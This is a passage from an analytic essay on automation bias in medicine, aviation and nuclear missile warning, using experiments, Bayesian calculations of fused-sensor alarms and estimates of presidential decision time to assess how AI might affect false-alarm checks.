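Medicine offers better evidence about professionals, because researchers can plant errors in the advice doctors receive on cases with known answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

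| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but even they incorrectly rated most of the mammograms that came with one. All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test without planted errors would not have shown the difference between them.

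Errors in a language model's advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

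Because the average covers all six cases, the loss was probably larger on the three with planted errors. Participants did not have to use the recommendations, and all had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The training did not prevent the loss, though it may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them much more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect support made them much less accurate than they were with no AI support.

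Some evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't measure how often they would have caught a serious error.

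There are warnings about intelligence analysts' reliance on AI, but few measurements of how often they catch its mistakes. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. The false report about the Chinese ship is consistent with that concern, but one incident can't show how often this happens.

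### Rejecting a machine that is right

People also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half of the physicians used a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have gained little from the model because they distrusted it, and others because they asked it the wrong questions.

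In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four ninths of them, or roughly 524 rounds in total, and the analysis covers 516. If it does include rounds in which the AI agreed, the paper counts cadets who correctly kept their answer as having rejected the advice, and the true rejection rate is much lower.

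Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as accepting a mistaken one. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that always favored human judgment would not have helped.

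Repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore later ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after it had failed. The temptation to ignore alarms is strong in missile warning, where nearly every track is false.

Reducing false tracks should ease this problem, but it may worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore become less careful as the software improves. Better software is still preferable because it passes fewer errors to the operator, but operators who caught the old system's frequent errors may not catch the rarer errors of its replacement.

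### The Patriot shootdowns

How much people rely on a machine depends on what their organization teaches them as well as on individual psychology. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people. Patriot's software is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

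Crews normally accepted the machine's classification because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time. A crew member who doubted the classification therefore had to depart from normal practice, which most people probably won't do under time pressure.

Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's bias from errors that come from the senior people who set standing procedures. Such an error occurs when the procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The researchers' experiment could not detect this kind of error, because no commander had told the cadets what to do with the advice. Operators who do very well in tests could still pass on false alarms if their warning center's rules require them to forward any alert above a certain score.

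*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents case studies of Army and Navy air defense, Tesla's driver assistance, and incidents with Boeing and Airbus aircraft. It concludes that leaders can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes. Anyone auditing a warning center should therefore read its operating procedures and training materials as well as test its staff.

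### Which remedies worked

In another experiment for NASA, Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 students in the same flight simulator. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. The researchers told some that they *could* check the aid's instructions, told others that they *must*, and explained to others what omission and commission errors were and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Separately, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether airline pilots made fewer errors when held accountable for their performance.

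*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether showing physicians a model's reasoning would protect them from its biased answers. The table compares its results with those of the nuclear crisis experiment, in which one group had earlier seen the AI give a clearly unreasonable warning.

| Remedy | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain both errors and how to avoid them | Skitka | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6; omission errors did not fall |
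| Tell people they must verify | Skitka | 3.31 of 6, no reliable improvement |
| Display "Verify" with each instruction | Skitka | No effect |
| Add a second person | Skitka | No effect on either error |
| Impose accountability | Mosier and colleagues | No significant effect |
| Show the model's reasoning | *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* | Did not remove the harm |
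| Let people see the AI fail | Tao | Launches after a wrong warning were 9.1%, against 31.4% |

Training that explained the errors cut commission errors by about a third, but students who had it still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. None of the measures in that experiment reduced omission errors. Omissions are harder to catch because no alert appears on the screen for a trained person to question. For software that hides tracks, changing what people see and do is probably a better remedy than training.

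One such change is to have people do the work themselves from time to time. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established that returning control to the operator at intervals can prevent the decline in monitoring. In a warning center, operators could regularly sort a batch of unfiltered tracks by hand, which would also maintain the skill they need to question the filter.

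Skill in the task seems to protect people from a machine's mistakes better than general knowledge of AI does, though no experiment here compares the two directly. The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to give the right rating despite a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents, but it included only about 20 of them. If software takes over the routine sorting, new officers may never gain such experience.

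The second person's failure matters because nuclear procedures often rely on pairs. Both students looked at the same screen, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. By contrast, the people who helped in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were at other centers and had other data.

A second AI isn't necessarily an independent check either. Tao also ran the nuclear crisis on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models now long out of date. In the last crisis, neither model launched when it wasn't given the AI assessment. With the assessment, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Newer models may do better, but a model meant to check another should receive the underlying data without the other's conclusion.

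The table simplifies the evidence on accountability. Imposing accountability made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, having people sign a form is unlikely to make them feel accountable.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. An officer who sincerely says after an exercise that the radar confirmed the alert may be wrong, so reviewers should compare such accounts with a record of what was on the screen.

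The review of medical education reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs encouraged users to verify the output independently. The NASA presentation recommends transparency as a remedy. A display that shows the readings against the software's conclusion seems a more promising way to provide it than one that gives the case for the conclusion.

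People are often advised to judge before seeing the machine's answer, but the experiments above can't show how much this helps. Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks all judged first, so no comparison group saw the advice first. The reversal rates of 58 and 67 percent show that judging first isn't enough when people can't go back to the evidence. Judging first does create a record of what the person thought without the machine. If that judgment goes up the chain with the final one, senior officers can see when the software changed someone's mind.

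More time might also help, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. In the aircraft task, the harder rounds combined less time with more obscured pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, but both groups still followed bad advice. Time probably helps only when people have something to check and a way to check it.

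Seeing the AI fail had the largest effect in the table, reducing launches almost to the 8.8 percent rate of the group without AI. But the last crisis contained only a wrong warning. People who had stopped listening to the AI would have produced the same result, and they would also have ignored a correct warning. Researchers need to test this method with both correct and wrong warnings before anyone adopts it as training.

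### What does not carry over to a warning center

Most people in these experiments were not experts in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed research on how people rely on AI and found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About a third of the studies used simulated AI. West Point cadets are closer to warning officers, but they have not spent years learning how one system behaves.

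Wrong advice was also far more common than it would be in a working warning system. The aid in the flight simulator gave wrong instructions on 6 percent of events, the suggestions given to radiologists were wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, and the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. An officer might work for years without seeing the software report a large attack that isn't happening. Research on consistently accurate aids suggests such a rare error would be harder to catch. But a report of a large attack is so extraordinary that it might get much more scrutiny than a gauge reading or an aircraft's tail.

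Participants in a laboratory don't believe that a mistake will kill millions of people, and Tao points out that this could bias the results in either direction. High stakes might make people more vigilant and more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But stress, complexity and time pressure impair thinking, and a real system would combine far more than 25 indicators, too many for people to check.

Real decisions also pass through conferences, where one skeptic with good evidence may be enough to stop an alarm. None of the experiments included a conference. Conferring could make the system much safer than its members would be individually, unless they all look at the output of the same software.

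The rates above therefore cannot be used as the error rate of a particular warning crew. Realistic exercises can measure how a crew responds to false alarms, but its response to a real attack is harder to establish because exercise designers, like people who train models, have no real example of an attack to work from.

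## Calculating what a combined warning is worth

When officers accept a warning, the chance that it is real depends on how well they checked it and on the *base rate*, which is how often attacks happen. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor gives far more false alarms than true ones.

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20 percent, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

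odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if an attack is under way, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is no attack. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the estimated probability of an attack.

### One alarm, two alarms and a shared fault

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any sensor reports, the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years. An infrared satellite system and a radar system each detect 99 percent of real attacks, and each gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, or about once in three years.

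The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99,999. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, so it raises the odds to 990 to 99,999, about 1 to 101. The chance of an attack is still about 1 percent.

If the other system also raises an alarm, and the two systems fail independently, the odds rise by another factor of 990, to 980,100 to 99,999. That is about 9.8 to 1, or a probability of 91 percent. This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology. If the second system should have detected an attack by now and hasn't, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.999, and the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000.

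Independence here means that, when there is no attack, a false alarm on one system makes a false alarm on the other no more likely. Now suppose that both systems send their data through the same fusion software, and that on 1 day in 10,000 a fault in this software produces false alarms on both channels together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to work separately. The calculation changes as follows:

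- If there is an attack, the probability of two alarms is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.
- If there is no attack, the shared fault produces two alarms with probability 0.0001, and coincidence adds 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The total is about 0.000101.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.9801 ÷ 0.000101, or about 9,704.
- The odds are 9,704 to 99,999, or about 1 to 10.3, which is a probability of 9 percent.

An officer would see the same two alarms either way, but the probability of a real attack would be 91 percent without the shared software and 9 percent with it.

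### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer now checks the double alarm. If the reviewer accepts 99 percent of real alarms and rejects 90 percent of false double alarms, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.10, or 9.9. It raises the odds of an attack to about 96,070 to 99,999, a 49 percent chance. A reviewer who usually defers to the machine might accept the same share of real alarms but reject only 20 percent of the false ones. That reviewer's confirmation has a ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24, and raises the chance of an attack only from 9 to 11 percent.

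Counting days gives the same results. The table imagines 10 million days, of which 100 bring an attack.

| What officers have | Attack days on which this happens | Other days on which this happens | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two alarms through shared software | 98 | 1,010 | 9% |
| The same, confirmed by the careful reviewer | 97 | 101 | 49% |
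| The same, confirmed by the deferring reviewer | 97 | 808 | 11% |

The shared fault causes 1,000 of the 1,010 false double alarms. Perfect sensors would prevent only the other 10, and the chance that a double alarm meant an attack would still be about 9 percent. A third sensor would not help if its data went through the same software and the fault affected all three channels. Spending on better or additional sensors therefore does little until someone deals with the shared software.

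The calculation also assumes that the careful reviewer catches 90 percent of false alarms caused by a fault that affects both channels. Such a fault can make infrared and radar appear to agree, so a reviewer who catches 90 percent of ordinary false alarms, in which the sensors disagree, may catch far fewer of these. If a second careful reviewer with separate evidence also confirmed the warning, the chance that it was real would rise from 49 to about 90 percent. A second reviewer who looked at the same screen and made the same mistakes would add nothing, which fits Skitka's finding that pairs of students did no better than individuals.

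Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the alarm and the person as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of this overlap. Participants monitored a system alongside an automatic alarm. Their information was independent of the alarm's, partly independent of it, or dependent on it. The more the person and the alarm relied on the same information, the worse they did together at telling normal from abnormal states. In the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought more typical of real life, the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

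### What a crisis does to the numbers

An attack is more likely in a crisis, even before any sensor reports one, so the next table repeats the calculation with different starting chances and everything else unchanged. A daily chance of 1 in 1,000 amounts to about 3 percent over a month-long crisis, and 1 in 100 amounts to about 26 percent.

| Chance of attack per day | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two through shared software | Careful reviewer confirms | Deferring reviewer confirms |
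|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% | 49% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100, one alarm makes an attack as likely as two independent alarms would if the prior were 1 in 100,000. Requiring less sensor evidence in a crisis is therefore reasonable in principle, and warning centers seem to have done so. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the United States and Russia require evidence from two types of sensor in calm times but only one in a crisis.

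Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command quoted in Barrett and colleagues' appendix, says that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one sensor would be enough. Blair adds that NORAD worried about sabotage and thought it could justify treating an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. Under that rule, a software crash and an alarming intelligence report could together produce a high-confidence warning even if no sensor had detected a missile. Russian practice may be partly similar. The appendix cites an account in which a satellite signal matters less once Russian forces are on high alert, and radar data alone can support an attack signal, though under somewhat stricter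 criteria.

Such rules work only if the intelligence is independent of the sensors. Suppose a report raises the daily chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and two alarms then arrive through shared software. The table gives 91 percent. But if the same software also produced the report, and a fault that causes false alarms also causes false reports, the report would accompany the alarms whether or not an attack was under way. Its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the correct probability would still be the 9 percent given by the alarms alone. Officers would believe 91 percent because they had counted the same fault as both intelligence and sensor evidence.

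The same mistake can happen without a fault. If a program uses news of the crisis to interpret an ambiguous heat signature as a launch, the alert already takes the crisis into account. An officer who then finds the alert more credible because of the crisis counts the crisis twice. Intelligence that raises the starting chance should therefore come from sources and software that play no part in the alert. If it doesn't, the officer should at least be told.

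A crisis also makes false alarms more common, because forces move, exercises look threatening and analysts report things they would normally ignore. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* describes one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The US military command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort bringing Syria's president home, the bomber had a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's plans, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

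People took the coincidence as evidence that the reports were connected. If a crisis raises the starting chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 but also makes false double alarms ten times as common, two alarms through shared software imply about a 49 percent chance of attack. An analyst who updates only the starting chance will overestimate it at 91 percent.

### What the accident models assume

Models of accidental nuclear war extend this arithmetic from a single warning to a year of warnings. Barrett and colleagues use a fault tree in which a false alarm leads to war only if it passes through the warning conferences and a leader then decides to launch. They estimate the annual chance of such a launch by the United States or Russia, with a mean of 2 percent, a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. They advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular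 values. About half the estimated risk comes from crises, although under the model's assumptions the two countries would be in crisis less than 0.2 percent of the time.

The model treats false alarms as independent random events that arrive at a constant average rate. If that holds, the number of overlapping false alarms rises with the square of the rate. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, and their most likely figure for the average time needed to resolve one is 3.5 minutes. If these conferences came at random, one would begin during another about once in 80 years at the lowest rate and about once in two years at the highest. Software that halved the false alarms on independent channels would cut overlaps by three quarters, but a fault shared between channels could cancel that gain.

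An earlier model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey reached a more alarming result from stronger assumptions. Marsh (1985) explains in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* that they counted conferences about possible threats as false alarms and assumed automatic retaliation if an alarm took too long to resolve. Using NORAD's data, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* that under launch on warning, there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

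Marsh objected that more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling conferences could explain the rising number of conferences, and that such models left out the people who decide. The objection is sound, because a conference shows only that someone looked at a signal, which they may not have believed. But Marsh also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under the more cautious policy the thesis examined. The models give different estimates of the risk, but in all of them acting on less evidence raises it.

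### Where to set the alarm threshold

Moving an alarm threshold changes both how strongly an alarm indicates an attack and how likely the system is to miss one. The table shows three invented settings for a pair of independent sensors, assuming a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack each day.

| Threshold | Each sensor detects | Each sensor's false alarms | Attacks that set off both | Two alarms mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
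| Low | 99.9% | 1 day in 100 | 99.8% | 9% |
| Medium | 99% | 1 day in 1,000 | 98% | 91% |
| High | 90% | 1 day in 10,000 | 81% | 99.9% |

The high setting makes a double alarm almost conclusive but fails to give the second confirmation in nearly one attack in five. Every setting trades false alarms against missed confirmations. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, ran experiments using two alarm thresholds on a display that warned student pilots of possible collisions. The higher threshold caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms, while the lower one caught 42 and gave 16.

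Statistics alone can't settle which setting is best. Scurich (2022), who applies signal detection theory to aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgment. The theory can then combine that judgment with the base rate.

Suppose officials think a mistaken launch would be 100 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack. They should then launch only if the odds that an attack is real are at least 100 to 1, or just over 99 percent. Starting bomber engines by mistake does much less harm, so odds of 1 to 100, or about 1 percent, might be enough. If a warning puts the probability of an attack at 9 percent, that would justify starting the engines but not launching missiles. Even at 91 percent, a launch would have a 1 in 11 chance of striking a country that hasn't attacked. Each action needs its own threshold, and if officials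 don't choose it, an engineer or a contractor will in effect choose it for them.

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to get the best balance of detections and false alarms from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this doesn't give the best results from the alarm and operator together, because the operator's response depends on workload and how often the alarm sounds. Frequent false alarms also cause the cry-wolf effect. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods found that the combination can outperform the operator alone only when false alarms are relatively rare.

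Wickens and Colcombe's own results partly contradict this. With the lower threshold, pilots responded less readily to alarms, but their accuracy and their performance on a second task improved. But more than half of the events in that study were real conflicts. In missile warning, where almost no alarm means an attack, a similar change could add very many false alarms for each extra detection. An oversight body should ask for results from operators and software working together at a realistic base rate, as well as the software's own scores.

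### Why a confidence score for an attack can't be calibrated

A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, events with a score of 97 percent are real 97 percent of the time. Developers can check this for a score that means "this is a rocket" but not for one that means "this is a nuclear attack", because they have no recorded nuclear missile attack to compare it with. Every past warning of a large missile attack was false, so a score fitted to that record alone would always be close to zero.

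Simulated attacks provide training examples but introduce an artificial base rate. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on that mixture. A score of 97 percent then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32. If the real chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, the odds after the warning are 32 to 99,999, so the chance of an attack is about 1 in 3,000 when the officer sees a score of 97 percent.

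Developers can correct for this by entering a more realistic base rate, but someone has to choose it. If experts put the daily chance of attack somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the probability of attack after two alarms through the shared software ranges from 1 to 49 percent. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls such figures "fuzzy" because they may rest on little evidence. It separates uncertainty about the event from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and a single score on a screen doesn't show the second kind.

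The accident models have the same problem when they estimate what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues had only one relevant case for estimating the chance that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm in calm times. That case was the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and nobody launched. Their formula turns this into an average probability of one third. They had no cases for a crisis, so the formula gives an average of one half. These values reflect the lack of data and are little evidence of how presidents behave.

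The rate of shared faults is almost as hard to establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that these faults occur on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, a program would have to run for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a shared fault. Replaying recorded data can speed this up, but only for faults that the recordings can trigger. If the developers retrain the model, the count of fault-free days should arguably start again.

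A warning center could still usefully show officers separate statements, such as "rocket launch: 99 percent, checked against 400 launches" and "attack: not calibrated", so that they know which estimate rests on experience. Finer grades of alarm may not help. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level between alarm and silence.

### When fusion beats separate channels

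Fusion can still be useful, because separate channels discard information. Each one reduces a measurement to "alarm" or "no alarm" before anyone compares them. Suppose each sensor raises an alarm only for readings at least 500 times as likely with a missile as without one. A dim missile produces an infrared reading and a radar reading that each have a ratio of 300, so neither sensor raises an alarm. Software that combines the original readings gets 300 × 300, or 90,000, which means a 47 percent chance of an attack at the usual starting chance.

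Fusion can also remove false alarms, as Saltini and colleagues expect. Two unrelated false alarms will rarely match in place, time and direction, so software that compares these details can reject most coincidences. Good fusion can therefore reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do.

This advantage depends on the sensors' errors being independent, or on the software accounting for any dependence between them. If one cause, such as jamming or stray test data, affects both readings, multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence. The software's training data also needs to include events like the one being assessed, which is doubtful for a new missile or a large attack.

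Finally, the software must cause fewer false double alarms than it prevents. In the example, perfect fusion could prevent the 10 coincidental double alarms in 10 million days, but the software's own fault adds 1,000. If the fault occurred on only 1 day in 10 million, a double alarm would mean about a 99 percent chance of a real attack, which is better than with separate channels. The software breaks even if the fault occurs on about 1 day in a million, a rate too low to prove in any realistic period of service.

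A separate line to one sensor avoids much of this problem. Suppose an officer who sees the fused double alarm phones the radar site, where the crew's screen doesn't use the fusion software. On the 98 attack days with a double alarm, the crew sees missiles. On the 1,010 days with a false double alarm, the crew sees something on the 10 days of real coincidence and about one of the 1,000 days with a software fault. If the crew confirms the alarm, the chance of an attack is 98 in 109, or 90 percent, almost as high as with fully independent channels. If the crew sees nothing, the alarm is almost certainly false. The officer keeps the benefits of fusion and can still detect its shared fault, if there is time to call.

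## Counting the minutes available for judgment

A call to a radar site can expose a false double alarm, but only if someone has time to make it. The time available depends on the incoming missile's flight time and on how long before impact the President must decide whether to launch, since American missiles would have to leave their silos before it lands.

Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former launch officer, estimated in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that a missile from the other side of the planet would reach US territory in 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in 15.

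### The American time budget

The time available is easiest to count backward from impact. Once the President has chosen an option, the Pentagon center checks the President's code in a few seconds and takes a couple of minutes to prepare and send the order. The crews then take a little over a minute to complete their checklist. Blair estimates that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the President gives the order. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reached high altitude. Seven minutes is the safer figure for planning, because a missile that has just left its silo may still be close enough to the incoming explosions to be destroyed. To launch before a land-based missile lands, the President therefore has to decide by about minute 23 to 25.

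After launch, the sensors need time to detect the missile and raise an alert. The table uses figures for China's satellites, which reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center in three to four minutes. American satellites may be faster.

| Stage | Land-based missile (minutes) | Submarine missile (minutes) | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole flight | 30 | 15 | Nothing |
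| Detection and first alert | 3–4 | 3–4 | Seconds, perhaps a minute |
| Assessment and conference | 8.5–19.5 | 4–7, including briefing and decision | Some of the sorting, none of the phoning |
| Briefing the President | 0.5 or more | Included above | A little, with a clearer display |
| President's decision | 2–10 | Included above | Nothing, unless software takes over part of the decision |
| Sending the order, launch and climb | 5–7 | 5–7 | Very little |

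The figures for assessment and conference are what remains after subtracting the time for every other step. A land-based missile leaves 19 to 22 minutes between the first alert and the last moment for an order, and sources disagree about how much of that the President would get. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best, because officers need most of the time to establish that an attack is under way. Blair describes high-threat situations in which the President has six minutes or less after a briefing as short as 30 seconds. Blair's slightly earlier estimate, reported by The Japan Times (2017), was 10 minutes at most. Nobody has timed a real case, so these estimates are informed guesses about how quickly officers would work.

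A submarine-launched missile leaves only four to seven minutes for the assessment, conference, briefing and decision combined. A six-minute decision would use nearly all of that time or exceed it. If the missile is aimed at Washington rather than the silos, there are three to five more minutes, because only the order has to get out before it lands.

The conference may also start without the people it is meant to bring together. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over about a decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the President alone with the STRATCOM commander.

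These deadlines apply only if the President wants to launch the silo-based missiles before they can be hit. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that a President can always wait. If an attack threatened only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would survive, along with the submarines, so there would be little reason to hurry. The pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. They consider such an attack extremely unlikely, though the displays showed one in the false alarm of November 1979.

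### Other countries' clocks

Russia and the United States have about the same warning time for a land-based missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the flight at less than 30 minutes, and a missile launched from a submarine near either country would leave less time. It is much less clear how Russia divides that time between officers and the President. Russia may have more to lose by waiting because it depends heavily on land-based missiles.

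On the other hand, Russia has a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", for retaliating if its leaders are killed. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, the former State Department official Chris McGuire attributes the system to Russian distrust of the people in the chain of command. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch before an attack is certain.

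China is moving toward launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". In its annual report on China, the Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practicing this capability for the rest of the decade. The Washington Times (2025) took the 90-second detection figure from that report. The Heritage Foundation cites the same report's finding that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles very likely intended for launch on warning. If China needed as long as the United States to send an order and launch, its leaders would also have 19 to 22 minutes between alert and order.

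China may use that time differently. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China is unlikely to automate retaliation. But it finds that Chinese interest in fusing data from different types of sensor, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, could undermine confirmation by two separate types of sensor. China would then save time by weakening the check that makes an alarm from both types credible.

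India and Pakistan have far less time because they are neighbors. For a short-range missile on its most efficient path, the flight time is roughly the square root of (2 × distance ÷ gravitational acceleration). New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometers apart, so the formula gives 378 seconds, or a little over six minutes. The engine burn adds perhaps another minute. A flight of 2,000 kilometers would take about 11 minutes.

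If an alert took three to four minutes, as in China, leaders in New Delhi or Islamabad would have two to four minutes left before impact. That is less than the United States needs just to send an order and launch. Even with instant detection, a person would have almost no time to judge the warning, so neither country could launch on warning of such an attack and still claim meaningful human review.

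### Which checks fit

The checks that exposed past false alarms also take time. The slowest useful check is often confirmation from a second sensor, because a radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon. The distances and the curvature of the Earth suggest that the Greenland radar would first detect a missile from a Russian silo roughly seven to ten minutes after launch. A coastal radar might detect a submarine missile after three to five minutes if the radar faces the right way. These and the other times in the table are rough estimates.

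| Check | Time needed | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Crisis lasting days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at individual sensor readings by a separate route | About 1 minute | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Compare with announced launches and objects in orbit | Seconds with software, minutes by hand | Fits | Fits only with software | Fits |
| Wait for radar, then call the site | Until minute 9–12, or minute 5–7 for a submarine missile | Fits | Fits only if the President decides very fast | Not relevant before a launch |
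| Keep tracking until the predicted impact time passes | The whole flight | Does not fit | Does not fit | Not relevant before a launch |
| Trace an intelligence report to its sources | Probably hours | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

For a land-based missile, suppose the President gets a 30-second briefing and six minutes to decide. The briefing must then begin between minute 16.5 and minute 18.5. If the radar check is finished by minute 9 to 12, officers still have between 4.5 and 9.5 minutes to discuss the result and get the President on the line. An official who says there is no time for a second sensor in this case is probably wrong, or is assuming delays that should be written down and examined.

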